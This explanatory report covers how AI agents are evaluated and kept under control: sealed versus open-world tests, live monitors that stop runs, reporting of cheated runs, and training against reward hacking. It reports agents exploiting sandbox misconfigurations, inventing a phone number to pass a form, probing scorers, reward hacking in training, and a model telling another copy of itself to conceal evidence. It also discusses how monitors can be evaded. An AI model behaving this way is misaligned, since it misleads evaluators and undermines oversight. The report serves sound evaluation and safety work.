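Isolating the test environment protects third parties better than it protects the accuracy of the score. Isolation keeps agents from looking up solutions online, but they can still find an answer that someone left inside the sandbox, or use millions of tokens looking for an exit that doesn't exist. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found no model that had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used.

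### Sealed tests and open ones

AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because a scenario without it is less realistic and a less useful guide to what attackers could do with the model. An agent that fails in a sealed test may only have lacked a tool that any attacker could download. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations need the internet, and wants to determine case by case whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

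Safeguards involve the same trade-off. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. But those classifiers are meant to block activity such as writing attacks, which cyber evaluations measure, so evaluators can't simply leave them on.

*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) suggests a middle course called shadow execution. The agent works with realistic copies of real services, but any irreversible action either waits for approval or has no effect. An agent could then try to publish a malicious package without anyone being able to install it. However, agents may learn to expect copies. One of Anthropic's models has already wrongly concluded that the real internet was a full replica, and that mistake becomes more reasonable as evaluators build better replicas.

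Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts a few long, messy tasks, usually in the real world, and people study its logs closely instead of relying on an automatic score. A benchmark task has to be precise enough to score automatically, which also makes it easier for developers to train for. Human helpers can get the agent past obstacles that have nothing to do with the skill under test, such as a puzzle meant to keep bots out. In the App Store test, the agent needed five interventions, and they attribute only one to a limitation of the agent.

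That agent also had no answer key to find, but it still took a shortcut. It made up a phone number for Apple's form, and Apple approved the app anyway. Kapoor and colleagues found out only later, from the logs.

They chose to tell the agent that it was being tested. They argue that this does little harm in a capability test, because a success demonstrates the ability whether or not the agent knew. This argument holds for honest successes, but it doesn't help to interpret a failure, since an agent that knows it is being tested may look for the test system instead of doing the work.

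Sealed tests are better for comparing models because evaluators can repeat them hundreds of times under the same conditions. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models and that online information changes from year to year. Sealed tests are also safer for testing dangerous skills. Apple can reject a poor app, but the maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's test had never agreed to be part of an evaluation. The two kinds of test work best together. Evaluators can use sealed tests for attacks and comparisons, and open tests, on tasks where mistakes are reversible, to check whether high scores carry over to real work.

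### When to stop a run

Monitoring during a run prevents more harm than reading transcripts afterwards, if someone acts on what it finds. Anthropic now runs a classifier on its internal cyber tests that checks for aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects one of these, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

At OpenAI, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is the opposite of the June 2026 decision to let the run continue. It may matter more than the new monitors, because OpenAI had already received several warnings.

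OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. Both companies tested their monitors on incidents they had already studied, which are easier to catch than new ones.

False alarms are the main difficulty in security tests. Irregular says that most existing classifiers flag legitimate attacks that the task requires. If the monitor ends the run at each false alarm, the score falls. Suppose an agent would solve 50% of its tasks, and the monitor wrongly stops 8% of its runs, regardless of whether they would have succeeded. If stopped runs count as failures, the score is 46%. Blocking only the flagged action and letting the agent continue would preserve more of the data, but the agent would learn where the limit is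 and might look for a way around it.

Agents also need a way to quit a task, such as the option to ask for human help, which reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench. With that option, a model might quit hard but solvable tasks, so evaluators should count how often it quits tasks they know are solvable.

### What to publish

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, which is hard to do under a tight deadline. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. If a transcript takes 40 minutes to read, one person reading nonstop for 72 hours would finish 108 transcripts.

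An evaluator should also state which transcripts it searched. Anthropic's July review missed a set of runs with internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts from testing and training for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

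METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of how to handle cheated runs. It gives the result under all three scoring rules, so readers who disagree with the standard rule can still use the evaluation.

Shao and colleagues would also want evidence that the shortcut changed the score. In their audit, they check whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the affected work earned credit. An agent that reads a hidden file but doesn't use it in its answer has not inflated its score. AISI might still count the same run as cheating, so evaluators need to report both a cheating rate and an estimate of how much the shortcuts inflated the score. Shao and colleagues also recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, agents, scaffold or scorer change.

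Alongside a compute curve, evaluators could publish the share of cheated and stopped runs at each token budget, so readers can see whether extra tokens produced more solutions or more probing. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting both cost and capability and releasing the logs, which would let outsiders check such figures.

None of this is compulsory. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on evaluation in July. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to mandate them. For now, developers have the most power to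 enforce rules, because they decide who may test an unreleased model. Anthropic's conditions for its partners seem sensible, but they mean that a company under evaluation sets terms for its evaluators.

### Testing in several setups

Security researchers have long dealt with malicious software that looks for signs of an analyst's sandbox and behaves harmlessly if it finds them. Aonzo and colleagues argue that any system that can detect a test may behave differently in it, though they don't claim that AI agents are malicious. They recommend running the same tasks with different scaffolds, tools, logging and response times, and reporting the worst case. They would also treat an agent's repeated checks of the system as a warning sign, limit what agents can access, and repeat audits at unpredictable times after release.

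This is an argument by analogy, which Aonzo and colleagues did not test on agents. OpenAI's hundredfold result gives some support to the first recommendation, because testing in only one of its two setups would have given a very misleading picture of the model.

For an evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous skill, the worst case is the model's highest legitimate score. But the highest score across several setups is partly luck. If a model's true success rate is 50% in each of five setups, with 100 independent runs in each, the best of the five scores will average about 56%. Evaluators can avoid this bias by repeating the best setup with fresh runs and reporting the score from those runs.

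Probing is also a weaker sign of concealment in an agent than in malicious software. AISI's agents often explore their environment for ordinary reasons, and the ExploitGym agents studied the scorer to pass the test, not to appear harmless. Probing is a good reason to read a transcript closely, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is hiding anything.

### Training models not to cheat

These measures would be less necessary if models didn't try to cheat. Anthropic finds that faulty training environments, which allow or require cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In February 2026, it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for various faults and reinstated them only after repairs. But some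 flawed environments stayed in training because staff dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms.

OpenAI plans to use more reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training, and to set thresholds for intervening in a training run. It also notes that a developer can't simply penalise all shortcuts, because finding a hidden shortcut is sometimes what a user wants.

The lower rates in newer Claude models suggest that training can help. AISI doubts that cheating will be easy to remove robustly, since researchers had reported this kind of behaviour in leading models more than a year before its study.

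A lower rate could also mean that models hide their cheating better. If c is the share of runs with cheating and d is the share of those that the evaluator detects, then, leaving aside false alarms, the visible rate is

v = c × d

A fall in v from 12% to 1% could come from a twelvefold drop in either cheating or detection. METR raised this concern about OpenAI's models, writing that it could become more worried if future ones misbehaved much less visibly than GPT-5.6 Sol. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included a model's attempts to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

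Training can make a model appear better behaved without improving its behaviour. When Anthropic rewarded Mythos Preview for honesty, the model learned to add too many disclaimers. Anthropic also accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of runs. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. When Anthropic added a live monitor to training, it modified the monitor so that the model would have no incentive to evade detection.

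Keeping some tests out of training provides a partial check. Anthropic did this for biased reasoning and found that extra alignment training reduced it on the unseen test. That is evidence of a broader change, but a model that had only learned to write more careful reasoning might also do well. According to METR, establishing whether models are just getting better at evading the monitors requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't have.
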